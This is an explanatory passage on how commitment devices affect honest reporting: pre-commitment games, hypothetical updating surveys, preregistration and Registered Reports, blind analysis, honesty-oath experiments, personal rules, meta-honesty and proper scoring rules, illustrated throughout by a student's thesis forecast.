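Suppose two players both have γ = 1.5 and δ = 0.9. The first has β = 0.5, so δ/β is 1.8, which is more than γ, and she commits and plays honestly. The second has β = 0.8, so δ/β is only about 1.13, and she does not commit and cheats when she loses. Both are equally greedy once they see the coin. The first player commits because the prize tempts her much less before the toss, while she still cares about the guilt.

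This resembles Ainslie's account in that people find it easier to give up a reward while it is distant. But the player in this experiment decided only a few seconds early, which is too short a delay to matter at any plausible daily discount rate. Ojima and Ikeda acknowledge that the delay is physically negligible and argue that the payoffs still seem abstract before the computer has moved. Perhaps the important difference is that the player doesn't yet know she has lost. The experiment therefore supports committing before the temptation is visible, but doesn't test how many days in advance the student should send her email.

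### What a refusal reveals

An honest player can also benefit from the option to commit. If γ is 0.8, she won't lie, but she has to resist the prize whenever she loses. Committing lets her avoid that effort, and in the model she commits whenever δ is greater than β. If δ is greater than β for everybody, all the honest players commit, and anyone who refuses must be planning to cheat, or at least will cheat when she loses.

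Honest people sometimes refuse to commit too, but a refusal is still evidence of cheating, because nobody can cheat in a round after committing to her hand. Suppose that 20 people in 100 will cheat, so all 20 refuse, and that ten honest people also refuse because they misread the screen. Then 20 of the 30 who refuse will cheat, so a refusal raises the probability that someone is a cheat from 20% to 67%.

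The results from Group C fit this. Participants were offered the option nine times, and those who refused it more often also reported more wins in the rounds without it, by about 4.4 percentage points per refusal. About 14% refused more than six times, and Ojima and Ikeda regard them as determined cheats. The option reduced excess wins only among those who refused it fewer than six times, as we would expect, since it can't restrain people who don't use it.

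Participants could have had mundane reasons for refusing, though. "Answer on the next page" was the first choice on the list, so someone clicking quickly might have picked it every time. Others might have answered early because it saved them a question later. In the model, the option works by making honesty feel easier, but here it would then have prevented some cheating without doing that.

Participants might also have committed in order to look honest to the researchers. If so, Ojima and Ikeda reasoned, the option to commit should have had more effect on people who thought false reports were wrong than on people who thought them acceptable. They found no clear difference, but their estimate was too imprecise to exclude a difference of two or three percentage points, which would be most of the effect in Group C. People who disapprove of lying may also cheat less to begin with, so the option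 would have less cheating to prevent.

The option reduced cheating most among people who scored low on a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers tend to be more impulsive, so this is somewhat better evidence for the model. But the researchers didn't measure anyone's γ, β or δ, so they are inferring the link to self-control. They also warn that the option might reduce cheating less when people have more to gain from it.

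### Getting used to refusing

In rounds with the option, Group C reported wins 41.4% of the time, compared with 38.1% for Group B. Group C's refusals of the option also rose faster than Group B's as the game went on. Refusing in one round made a participant more likely to refuse in the next, by about 11 percentage points in Group B and 15 in Group C, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

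Ojima and Ikeda conclude that refusal becomes a habit. In half of its rounds, Group C had to report its hand after seeing the computer's, so it got more practice at cheating. Participants might also have gradually noticed that they could cheat without consequences. Either explanation suggests that a supervisor who wants early emails should ask for one before every meeting. If she asks only before some meetings, her students will get used to answering in the office.

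Ojima and Ikeda did not preregister the study, meaning they didn't publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. They say in a footnote that they tried to limit arbitrary choices by deriving their hypotheses from a theory. This partly protects the two main results, since the theory predicts that the option will reduce cheating and that refusals will reveal dishonesty. It doesn't protect the conclusion about habit, which needs a new experiment because they developed their model of habit to explain what they had found.

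### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

A person can commit to a rule of inference by saying what she would conclude from a fact before she learns whether it is true. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, tried this in an online survey of 2,000 Americans. The survey covered eight political issues and a less divisive one, whether the swimmer Michael Phelps is the greatest Olympic athlete. Each person answered questions on five of the nine.

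One of the issues was crime. In 2020, New York and Los Angeles, the two largest cities with Democratic mayors, averaged 6.7 murders per 100,000 people. Participants guessed the figure for Fort Worth and Jacksonville, the two largest with Republican mayors. The actual figure was 13.5, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information*. Participants then said whether they thought Democratic mayors' policies lead to crime and whether they favoured rehabilitation over imprisonment.

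For each issue, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups:

- **Control.** About a quarter answered both opinion questions without learning the true figure.
- **Information.** Another quarter learned the figure first and then answered both questions.
- **Hypothetical.** The remaining half answered only one of the two questions, saying what they would think if the figure were such-and-such. They did this for three different figures, one of which was the true one. At the end of the survey, they learned which figure was true and answered both questions.

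A week later, the researchers asked everyone the opinion questions again.

People in the hypothetical group said the true figures would change their opinions considerably. But the answers of people who actually learned those figures were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. Opinions changed less than predicted mainly when the fact was unwelcome to the person's own party. With the murder rates, for example, mostly Republicans failed to change their minds as predicted.

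Lilley and Wheaton asked people how much they would change their views because it is hard to say how much they should. Someone who sees a surprising figure may reasonably suspect that it is wrong. By asking what she would think if the FBI's data showed 13.5, the researchers let her take any distrust of the FBI into account. They also didn't have to decide what a murder rate should imply about imprisonment, a question that evidence alone can't settle.

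People may exaggerate how open-minded they are, which weakens this method. Lilley and Wheaton suggest that people like to see themselves as willing to change their minds. If so, some of the gap comes from insincere answers to the hypothetical question, and people who learned the facts may have responded to them more reasonably than it seems. A person who is asked the same question three times, each time with a different figure, may also assume that her answers should differ.

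Stating an answer in advance seemed to hold people to it. When people in the hypothetical group learned the true figure, they came close to the answer they had said they would give. On the other opinion question about the same issue, they fell short almost as much as people who had made no such statement. After a week, they had moved away from their stated answers on the first question too, though less than on the second, a difference that was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the analysis.

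Participants may just have wanted to look consistent. In the plan they registered before the survey, Lilley and Wheaton (2021) wrote that if the method worked better for the question people had already answered, this would suggest "a demand effect rather than a true de-biasing", meaning that participants were giving the answer they thought the researchers expected. The researchers thought the pressure to be consistent should mostly have worn off after a week, so the small effect that remained is their best evidence that some people had changed their minds. But a week isn't long, and some participants may have remembered what they said. The method may mostly have changed r and left b unchanged.

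It also made distortion harder but not impossible. Participants could still break their word, as they could with an oath or promise, whereas a player who had declared "rock" couldn't change it to "paper".

The student could still use the method before she opens her log. She might write, "If the autumn chapter took more than ten weeks, my estimate for June is 0.35. If it took less, my estimate is 0.55." If she thinks there is a 25% chance that it took more than ten weeks, these numbers average out to her present 0.50, as they should. If the log then shows fourteen weeks, she can't easily tell herself that the autumn was exceptional and stay at 0.50. But she shouldn't expect the rule to carry over to related questions. If she has to decide whether to give notice on her flat, she should also write down in advance what she will do about the flat.

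### Research plans made before the data

A psychologist testing a new theory usually hopes that it is right, and journals have tended to prefer results that support the hypothesis. She also has many choices, such as which participants to exclude, which measure to use and when to stop collecting data. Suppose the theory is wrong, and each analysis has a 5% chance of supporting it by luck. If she tries ten independent analyses and reports whichever works, her chance of finding support is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still more than 5%. Researchers call this selective reporting p-hacking. In a related practice, HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), a researcher finds a pattern in her data and presents it as something she had predicted.

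Both practices resemble the student's asking one colleague after another about June and stopping at the first yes. The researcher may be as sincere as the student, because each choice can seem reasonable at the time.

Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Before she sees the data, the researcher files a dated plan that states her hypothesis, what evidence she will collect and how she will analyse it. The plan restricts both the evidence and the rule of inference, but only as far as its wording is precise. If it says "exclude careless participants", she can still decide who counts as careless after seeing the data, which she couldn't do if it said "exclude anyone who finishes in under three minutes". She can also depart from the plan, and readers will notice only if they compare it with the article. Lilley and Wheaton's plan lists the exact questions and intended comparisons, so a reader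 can see that they were worried about a demand effect before they knew the results.

Ojima and Ikeda write that studies of whether preregistration improves research have shown "mixed results at best". In one of the more favourable comparisons, Schäfer and Schwarz found in 2019 that 64% of preregistered publications in psychology had positive results, compared with 79% of the others. The median effect was also less than half as large in the preregistered ones. We would expect both differences if preregistration prevented p-hacking, but also if more careful researchers were more likely to preregister.

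A preregistered study can still go unpublished if its result is disappointing. Registered Reports address this by having reviewers assess the introduction and methods before the researchers collect data. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the article whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. The researchers then no longer need a positive result to get published.

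*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 Registered Reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but in only 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 96% is too high to be believable. Suppose a typical study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of studies would then have positive results. If half of the hypotheses were true, and false ones had a 5% chance of seeming true, the share would be

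0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5%

This is close to the figure for Registered Reports, although other combinations of assumptions would give the same number. Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that Registered Reports had fewer positive results because the format reduces selective publication, false positives, or both.

However, nobody assigned these studies to a format at random. Researchers might choose a Registered Report when they doubt the hypothesis, since they will get a publication even if it fails. They might also use the format to repeat earlier studies that they suspect were wrong. In both cases, there would be fewer positive results even if the format changed nobody's behaviour. A researcher who is confident of a striking result may see no need to have her plan approved first.

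O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, reduced this problem by matching each of 170 Registered Reports with two similar ordinary articles. The Registered Reports still supported fewer of their hypotheses, and their researchers shared data and materials more often. In a smaller comparison of 12 articles of each type, O'Mahony found some signs of HARKing in the ordinary articles and none in the Registered Reports. Matching articles by topic doesn't ensure that the researchers were equally confident in their hypotheses, and O'Mahony concludes that further research is needed to establish cause and effect. To test this, a journal could randomly choose which submitted plans to accept in advance and which to judge only once the results were in.

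Accepting a plan in advance assures a researcher of publication, but it doesn't remove every reward for a positive result. O'Mahony found that articles with more positive findings received more citations, and this was true of Registered Reports as well.

### Hiding the answer from the analyst

Researchers can't plan for everything. A detector may fail on the third day, or a tenth of the participants may turn out to have answered every question in six seconds. Blind analysis, a common method in particle physics, lets researchers deal with such problems after they see the data but before they see the answer.

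Suppose a team is measuring a quantity that an earlier team put at 50. A colleague adds a secret number, say 7, to every measurement. The team decides which readings to discard and how to correct for faulty equipment, and gets 54. Once the team agrees that the analysis is finished, the colleague reveals the 7. The result is 47, and the team reports it without further changes.

Without the secret number, they might have kept looking for faults until the 47 moved closer to 50. With the number hidden, they can't tell which corrections would bring them closer to 50, however much they still want that answer. So blind analysis, unlike the litany, doesn't require the analysts to care more about the truth. But it requires the colleague to keep the secret, and it fails if the analysts can guess the answer from something else, such as a side effect that shows which patients took the drug.

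The student could use a simple version of this with her log. She has to decide whether weeks spent mostly on teaching count as writing time, which will affect how long the autumn chapter seems to have taken. If a colleague keeps the log until she decides, she can't choose the rule that makes June look more likely.

### What the commitments leave open

These methods restrict different steps between the evidence and the report, so a person can follow one and still distort the result at another step.

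| Commitment | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring a hand first | The report | Whether to declare it |
| Stating how one would update | The rule of inference, for one question | Related questions, and whether to keep one's word |
| Preregistration | The evidence collected and the rule of inference | Vague wording, departures from the plan, and whether to publish |
| Registered Report | The evidence, the rule and the decision to publish | Which studies researchers submit |
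| Blind analysis | The rule of inference | Which evidence to collect, and whether to publish |

For example, the student's email restricts her report, but she chooses the number herself. If she sends it before looking at her log, she only commits herself to her existing error of 0.10. She would do better to decide how she will read the log, read it, and then send the email, all while the meeting is more than three and a half days away.

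Many people don't want to restrict themselves, even when they can. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) reports experiments with over 9,000 participants on situations that make it easier or harder to distort one's beliefs for one's own benefit. About 30% preferred to limit the distortion, while more than 40% preferred to make it easier, even if they had to pay for it. Ojima and Ikeda describe a similar result from Caliari and Soraperra, whose participants chose between a supervised lottery and one they could manipulate. Very few chose the supervised lottery when the other had the higher announced return.

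Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also randomly determined whether people got the situation they preferred. People who wanted to limit their own distortion behaved less selfishly only if they were put in the situation that limited it. So wanting undistorted beliefs wasn't enough, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the Litany of Tarski alone.

The supervisor could avoid refusals by requiring all students to email her their logs and estimates a week before the meeting. This would restrict the students who most want to exaggerate, who are also the least likely to volunteer. But she would no longer learn anything from who volunteers. If the email were optional, a student who never sent one would at least give her a reason to ask for the log.

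## Oaths, promises and personal rules of honesty

If the supervisor can't require emails, she can still ask for a promise. At the start of the meeting, the student says, "I'll give you the number I really believe." This is a soft commitment. The student can still say 0.80, but breaking her promise would trouble her conscience or hurt her reputation.

A promise might work by increasing k, the weight on the penalty for lying in the report formula, r = b + s/(2k). Doubling k from 0.5 to 1 would halve the student's exaggeration, and she would say 0.65. Everyone who exaggerates should then exaggerate somewhat less. But breaking a promise might instead carry a fixed penalty, however small or large the lie. The student gains only 0.045 by saying 0.80 instead of the honest 0.50, so a penalty of 0.05 would make her report honestly. A student who cared twice as much about approval would gain 0.175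 by claiming to be certain, so she would accept the penalty and say the same thing she would have said without it.

A promise might work only by bringing honesty to mind. If so, a reminder without a promise should work equally well, and either should work best just before the report. Or a promise might remove excuses. The student may tell herself that supervisors expect some optimism and that 0.80 isn't really a lie. She can still use that excuse after promising to "be honest", but not after promising to state the number she would bet on. If promises work this way, a precise promise should work better than a vague one. Finally, a promise might put her reputation at stake, because getting caught in a lie looks worse after she has given her word. In that case, promises should have little effect on people whose lies nobody can discover.

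None of these can correct an error she doesn't know about, such as the 0.10 in her belief.

### Twenty-one oaths and a tax

In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants sorted numbers into odd and even and earned a penny for every second they had left, or 49p on average. They then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount as a tax, which went to the Red Cross. Someone who reported no income kept about 17p more than an honest person and faced no penalty.

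One group of 953 people took no oath. Each of the others saw one oath and either ticked a box beside it or retyped it. They could also carry on without doing so, as about 2% did. The preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), gives the results for every wording, including these:

| Oath | Share of income reported | People who under-reported | Tax lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% | 21.9% |
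| Baseline: "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% | 18.1% |
| Baseline, but about "reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 18.5% | 11.6% |
| Baseline, plus a statement that the study forbids misreporting | 89.4% | 21.5% | 12.0% |
| Baseline, plus a statement that dishonest reporting is fraudulent | 88.2% | 22.2% | 13.7% |
| Baseline, plus "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% | 17.9% |
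| Baseline, but sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% | 18.5% |
| Baseline, plus "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% | 21.2% |

In the researchers' statistical model, ten of the 21 oaths clearly raised the share of income reported, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath nearly halved the tax lost. The top result among 21 oaths is probably due partly to luck, so the researchers lowered their estimate of that oath's effect from 8.5 points to 7.4.

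The most effective oaths named the behaviour, stated the rule or defined dishonesty. Oaths that mentioned what most people do or approve of also worked, as did one stating that dishonest reports would take money from the Red Cross. The effect of an oath stating that honest reports would bring the Red Cross more money wasn't statistically significant. Appeals to trust, empathy and character had little effect. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that these appeals might work better in public, since anonymous participants can't earn anyone's trust.

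The evidence that precise wording makes oaths work better by removing excuses is weaker than the table suggests. Once the researchers corrected for making many comparisons, none of the other 20 oaths was significantly better than the baseline oath. The baseline wasn't significantly better than no oath either, so its effect may lie anywhere between that of no oath and that of the other oaths. In Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, the behavioural economist Shaul Shalvi, who wasn't involved in the study, concluded that subtle hints aren't enough and that it is good to be clear. Specific wording is probably an improvement, but a larger direct comparison would have to confirm it.

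They also didn't test any of the wordings as a plain reminder, without the promise, so some of the benefit may have come from reading that misreporting was forbidden rather than from promising anything. Participants reported 87.4% of their income when the oath came just before the report and 85.0% when it came before the sorting task, a small difference in the direction we would expect if oaths work as reminders. Retyping the oath made little difference on average, but it raised the estimated effect of the most specific oath from 5.0 points to 12.6.

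### Nobody picked the winner

The collaborators, most of them experts on dishonesty, proposed 98 interventions and voted for the ones they thought most effective and practical. Before seeing the results, 34 of them forecast the effect of each oath tested, as did other behavioural scientists, people who work in finance and insurance, and laypeople.

| Forecasters | Correlation with actual effects | Average error |
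|---|---|---|
| Collaborators | 0.07 | 3.5 points |
| Other behavioural scientists | 0.17 | 4.0 points |
| Finance and insurance workers | 0.18 | 8.3 points |
| Laypeople | 0.18 | 8.8 points |

A perfect ranking would give a correlation near 1, and none of these is distinguishable from zero. The scientists knew roughly how large such effects tend to be, which kept their errors small, but they were no better than anyone else at predicting which oath would work best. A supervisor who writes an oath for her students should therefore put little trust in her own sense of what sounds binding.

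### How far the game can be trusted

The game was short, the stakes were pennies, and about three-quarters of participants were fully honest. Half of them guessed what the study was about, and some may have given up a few pence to behave as they thought the researchers wanted. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) reports that Sebastian Hafenbrädl, one of the researchers, suggested oaths may be especially useful where employees report things that are hard to verify. The game didn't test that, because the computer had recorded everyone's income and the reporting page showed a scale that ended at exactly that amount, so participants could have guessed that the researchers would see their lies.

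Other studies suggest that oaths have a real but small effect on average. *Committed (dis)honesty* (2024), a meta-analysis, found an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations, which fell to as little as 0.14 after correction for unpublished studies that found no effect. In the tax game, the effect was 0.09 for all oaths together and 0.20 for the best one. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found that oaths reduced the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth across seven preregistered studies with 7,566 people. When participants were also committed to another person, the reduction was only about 5% and could have been due to chance. Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues (2024), however, found that asking people to commit to the truth had no effect in the laboratory or online.

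### Calling a lie a lie

Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of a promise from that of a reminder in *Truth-telling under Oath*. In their laboratory in Montpellier, a computer rolled a die and showed the result only to a "sender", who told a "receiver" what it was. The receiver then picked a number, and the payments to both players depended on whether it matched the roll. Only the sender knew the payments, so she could lie to help herself, the receiver, both or neither, and she made one decision for each case.

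Half of the 240 senders were first asked, alone at a desk outside the laboratory, to sign an oath on their honour to tell the truth throughout the experiment. They could refuse, but 115 of the 120 signed. Separately, half of all senders read neutral instructions about choosing a message, while the rest read that they could tell the truth or lie.

| | No oath | Oath |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions, four decisions | 34.2% lied | 30.4% lied |
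| Instructions that mention lying, four decisions | 25.4% lied | 17.1% lied |
| Neutral instructions, one decision | 43.9% lied | 27.3% lied |
| Instructions that mention lying, one decision | 33.3% lied | 12.7% lied |

With four decisions, the oath made a clear difference only when the instructions called a false message a lie. Among senders who read the neutral instructions, those who lied under oath took a median of 37 seconds to decide, compared with 31 seconds for those who lied without one. Jacquemet and colleagues infer that the senders under oath knew a false message was a lie and hesitated, but took the neutral wording to mean that the experimenters allowed it. If so, they had the kind of excuse that a specific oath removes.

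The last two rows come from a later experiment with new participants, who made only one decision each. There the oath reduced lying under both sets of instructions, so clear wording may help an oath but may not be essential. Since the oath reduced lying even among people who had already read the word "lying", it seems to do more than remind them.

An oath can also reduce false testimony when lying is rewarded. *Does the oath enhance truth-telling in eyewitness testimony?* (Jacquemet, Launay and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants watched a video and some were paid in a way that rewarded dishonest answers about it. Taking an oath reduced deception by 39%, with a plausible range of 20% to 60%, and didn't make honest witnesses perform worse.

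### Who stops lying

In *Who'll stop lying under oath?*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) studied which liars change their behaviour under oath. In their first experiment, 129 people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35% tax, which went to the World Wide Fund for Nature.

| Share of income declared | No oath | Oath |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% | 20.6% of people | 16.7% of people |
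| 10% to 90% | 49.2% | 31.8% |
| More than 90% | 30.1% | 51.5% |

The group that declared almost nothing hardly changed. The middle group shrank, but those who remained in it still declared only roughly 35% of their income. The share of people who declared everything rose from 25% to 50%. So the oath seems to have made some partial liars fully honest without making the others lie any less.

A higher k can't explain this, since it should have made everyone's lies smaller. Jacquemet and colleagues propose that partial liars have no strong preference between honesty and money, and that the oath resolves their indecision. In support of this, partial liars who took no oath took a median of 85 seconds to decide, while those at either end took about 50 seconds or less. In a second experiment with several rounds, partial liars also changed their declarations most often.

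But a fixed penalty for breaking one's word would produce a similar pattern, because people who gain little by lying would become fully honest while those who gain a lot would behave as before. The slow decisions don't rule this out, since people who gain little by lying would be nearly indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and so might also decide slowly. Under either explanation, a promise would probably work on the student, who gains only 0.045 by exaggerating, but not on the classmate who most wants to please.

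### Signing at the top of the form

The best-known idea in this field was that people report more honestly if they sign a form before filling it in. In 2012, Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman published two laboratory experiments and a field experiment in support of it. In the field experiment, customers of an American car insurer reported their odometer readings, and a higher reading could raise their premium. Customers who signed a statement of honesty at the top of the form appeared to have driven about 10% further than those who signed at the bottom. The researchers proposed that signing first reminds people to be honest before they have a chance to lie. Since moving a signature line costs almost nothing, several government agencies adopted the practice.

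In 2020, Kristal, Whillans and the five original researchers reported that they couldn't reproduce the result. They found no benefit from signing first in five experiments that tested the same idea in somewhat different ways (4,559 participants in total) or in a close repeat of one of the laboratory experiments (1,235 participants). They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had very different odometer readings before anyone signed the form, which random assignment should have prevented.

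A year later, the blog Data Colada published evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. Real drivers cluster around a typical mileage, but in this data every distance up to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and nobody had driven further. The journal retracted the article in September 2021. In 2023, Data Colada presented evidence that somebody had altered data from one of the laboratory experiments. The researchers whose data it questioned have denied falsifying it.

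The failed replications are evidence against the claim that signing first works better than signing last. They didn't test whether an oath is better than no oath, because both groups signed. The tax game with 21 oaths doesn't support the original claim either, because it compared an oath well before the report with one just before it, and nobody signed afterwards. Jacquemet and colleagues had cited the 2012 article to explain why their participants swore first, but their own result comes from comparing those participants with people who took no oath.

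The history is also a reason to check who produced the evidence on oaths. Mazar and Ariely are among the many collaborators on the study of 21 oaths. Zickfeld, who wasn't involved in the 2012 article, handled and analysed the data. The team registered its plans in advance and made the data public, so others can look for the kind of irregularity that Data Colada found.

### One lie as a precedent

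A person can also make a rule for herself without telling anyone. Ainslie, who explained why people's preferences reverse as a reward comes near, called this a personal rule. He thought it works because people predict their own behaviour from what they have done before. If the student exaggerates today, she sets a precedent and has reason to expect that she will exaggerate at the next meeting too. Her choice today is therefore between a series of honest answers and a series of exaggerated ones.

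Suppose that the supervisor's smile is worth 3 instead of 6. During the meeting, the student still prefers it to the timetable that honesty would bring three days later, which is then worth 10/4 = 2.5. But suppose she thinks that today's answer will also decide what she says next week:

smiles: 3 + 3/8 = 3.38

timetables: 10/4 + 10/11 = 3.41

Now she prefers to be honest. Looking at the meetings together helps because next week's smile is far enough away for her to judge it calmly. If she discounted by a fixed percentage a day, adding meetings would never change her preference. Even with hyperbolic discounting, adding meetings doesn't always help. If the smile were worth 6, a year of weekly meetings wouldn't be enough to make her prefer honesty.

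A student's personal rule about honest forecasts depends on her treating each meeting with her supervisor as a precedent. She can always decide that today's meeting is an exception, perhaps because her funding is up for renewal. A rule against "serious exaggeration" makes such exceptions easy to justify. They are easier to notice if the rule forbids stating any number she doesn't believe. Ainslie warned that people can follow personal rules too rigidly. A student terrified of breaking hers might refuse to give her supervisor any forecast.

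### What a reputation is worth

Other people can treat a lie as a precedent too. Suppose the student gains G by lying once. With probability q, her supervisor finds out and trusts her less from then on, which costs her L in every later period. If d is the discount factor, the present value of a loss one period later, then the whole series is worth

dL + d²L + d³L + … = dL/(1 − d)

An honest policy therefore survives a one-off gain G if

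G < q·d·L/(1 − d)

With d = 0.9, L = 1 and certain discovery (q = 1), the limit is 9. If the supervisor has only a 10% chance of finding out, the limit drops to 0.9, so a temptation worth 2 would make the student lie. The limit also drops when the relationship is about to end. If only three meetings remain, it is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.4, even if discovery is certain.

For forecasts, q is usually low, since one missed deadline doesn't show that the student exaggerated. It is close to zero for what she says about her own happiness. Reputation therefore does least to keep the student honest when the supervisor has only her word to go on.

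A personal rule has an advantage here because the student knows when she is lying. If L is what she loses by no longer trusting her own resolutions, then q is 1 for any deliberate lie. But a student who has talked herself into believing 0.80 doesn't think she is lying when she reports it, so she escapes both the penalty and the guilt.

### Honesty about when one would lie

A rule never to lie also forbids some lies that most people think are right, such as telling a murderous police force that you aren't hiding refugees. Once someone admits one exception, other people can't tell where her exceptions end. As a solution, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Meta-Honesty* (2018) that a person should not lie where a normal, highly honest person wouldn't, and should be absolutely honest when someone invokes this code to ask in which circumstances she would lie or mislead people.

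The person hiding refugees could then say that she would lie to protect refugees if she were hiding any. To keep the secret, she must give the same answer when her attic is empty, and the questioner must not use hypothetical questions to find out whether anyone is there. The supervisor could ask, "Would you overstate your chances to stay on good terms with me?" If the student would, she has to say so, and the supervisor knows to mark her forecasts down.

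Zack Davis objected in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful Than One Might Initially Think* (2019) that people who want to mislead rarely need a literal lie, since they can choose which true things to say. Suppose the supervisor starts with a probability of 0.40 that the student will finish by June, and the student knows three facts that each double the odds and three that each halve them. If she mentions all six, the supervisor stays at 0.40. If she mentions only the first three, the odds rise from 2:3 to 16:3, and the supervisor ends up at 0.84 without having heard anything false.

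Yudkowsky's code can partly address this, because it also lets the supervisor ask when the student would mislead her. She could ask, "If you knew something that counted against June, would you tell me?" An honest "not always" would warn her that the three facts are a selection.

Davis's objection applies more strongly to self-deception. A student who has never noticed that she selects her facts will say that she always mentions the bad ones. Her answer is sincere and follows the code, but it is wrong. A strict rule against lying might even encourage her to believe what she wants to say, although Schwardmann and van der Weele found no evidence that people inflate their beliefs to avoid guilt about lying.

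She could instead adopt a rule about what she says besides the number, such as always giving her forecast together with the strongest reason against it. The supervisor can at least hear whether she gives a reason, and the student has to look for one first. If the only reason she can think of is trivial, they both have grounds to suspect that she hasn't looked very hard.

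## Paying for accuracy and separating the reporter's reward from the answer

A student who gives her strongest reason against June still sees her supervisor smile at a high number. Oaths and personal rules make exaggeration more uncomfortable, but they don't remove the reward for it. The supervisor could instead change that reward, either by paying her more for being right or by making sure she gets nothing extra for saying what people want to hear.

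Paying £50 for a correct yes or no tells the supervisor only which side of 0.50 the student is on. To learn the student's probability, she needs a payment that depends on the number, and the obvious one fails. Suppose she offers £50 minus £50 times the distance between the report and the outcome, where finishing counts as 1 and not finishing as 0. The distance that the student expects is

b(1 − r) + (1 − b)r = b + (1 − 2b)r

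If she believes 0.60, her expected penalty is 0.60 − 0.20r, which falls as her report r rises, so she does best to report 1. If she believes 0.40, she does best to report 0. The payment gives her an incentive to report an extreme even though nobody cares which answer she gives.

Under a proper scoring rule, a person maximises her expected payment by stating her actual belief. The best-known one is the quadratic or Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It uses the squared distance, as the penalty in the report formula did, so the student expects to lose

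(r − b)² + b(1 − b)

She can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when r = b. This is true for every b, so the rule is proper.

If the supervisor pays £50 × (1 − squared error), a student who believes the probability is 0.50 expects £37.50 for saying so. She expects £37 if she says 0.60, £33 if she says 0.80 and £25 if she claims to be certain. A large exaggeration is expensive, but one of 0.10 costs her only 50p, so even a small reward for a higher number will lead her to report somewhat more than she believes.

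The proof assumes that she cares only about her average payment and can't affect the outcome. Someone who dislikes risk may report a probability closer to 0.50 than the one she believes, because at 0.50 she gets the same amount whatever happens. She can also affect whether she finishes her own thesis. If she has reported 0.20, she gets £48 if she misses June and £18 if she finishes, so she gets £30 more by not finishing. Piller's worry about people who make their own predictions come true therefore applies here. The supervisor can avoid this by keeping the payment small compared with what finishing is worth, or by paying a colleague to make the forecast.

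### When somebody still wants a yes

The supervisor's approval comes back into the calculation through the report formula, r = b + s/(2k), where s is the reward for a higher number and k is the weight on accuracy. With s = 0.3 and a belief of 0.50, raising k has this effect:

| k | Report | Exaggeration (r − b) | Total overshoot (r − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
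| 3 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Multiplying k by six lowers her report from 0.80 to 0.55. An accuracy payment that affects only the report cannot lower it below 0.50, because s/(2k) shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. The evidence supports 0.40, so even a very large payment would leave the report at least 0.10 too high unless it led the student to go back to her log. Similarly, Engelmann and colleagues' larger prizes seemed to help only people who could get better evidence.

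A high k might also discourage the student from giving a forecast at all. Even if she is honest, she expects to lose k·b(1 − b) because June is uncertain. That is 0.125 when k is 0.5 and 0.75 when k is 3. To persuade her to take part, the supervisor would have to add a fixed sum, which wouldn't distort her report.

Removing the approval would work better. If s were zero, the student would report 0.50 even with k at 0.5. The supervisor probably can't stop herself from smiling, but she could have the graduate office collect the forecasts and show her only the average for all her students.

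### Paying partisans to be right

Between 1980 and 1988, under Ronald Reagan, unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% to 5.5%. When a national survey asked in 1988 whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980, over 80% of strong Republicans said better, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The Democrats may have sincerely believed otherwise, or they may have known, or been able to work out, that unemployment had fallen but not wanted to give a Republican president the credit. Political scientists call the second possibility partisan cheerleading, and *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) reviews the research on it. Paying for correct answers should reduce cheerleading but have little effect on sincere false beliefs.

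Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) reported two experiments of this kind in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. Small payments for correct answers and for "don't know" sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. The researchers concluded that the apparent gulf in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real".

The payment for "don't know" matters because people who have no idea of the answer otherwise lose no money by choosing the one that favours their party. Suppose a question has four options and a Democrat thinks them equally likely. If a correct answer pays $1, each option is worth 25 cents to her on average, so she may as well choose the one that makes Republicans look bad. If "don't know" pays 30 cents, choosing that option costs her 5 cents on average. Bullock and colleagues found that Americans know little about politics but often recognise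 this. Some of the usual gap between the parties' answers therefore seems to come from people who hold no firm belief about the facts.

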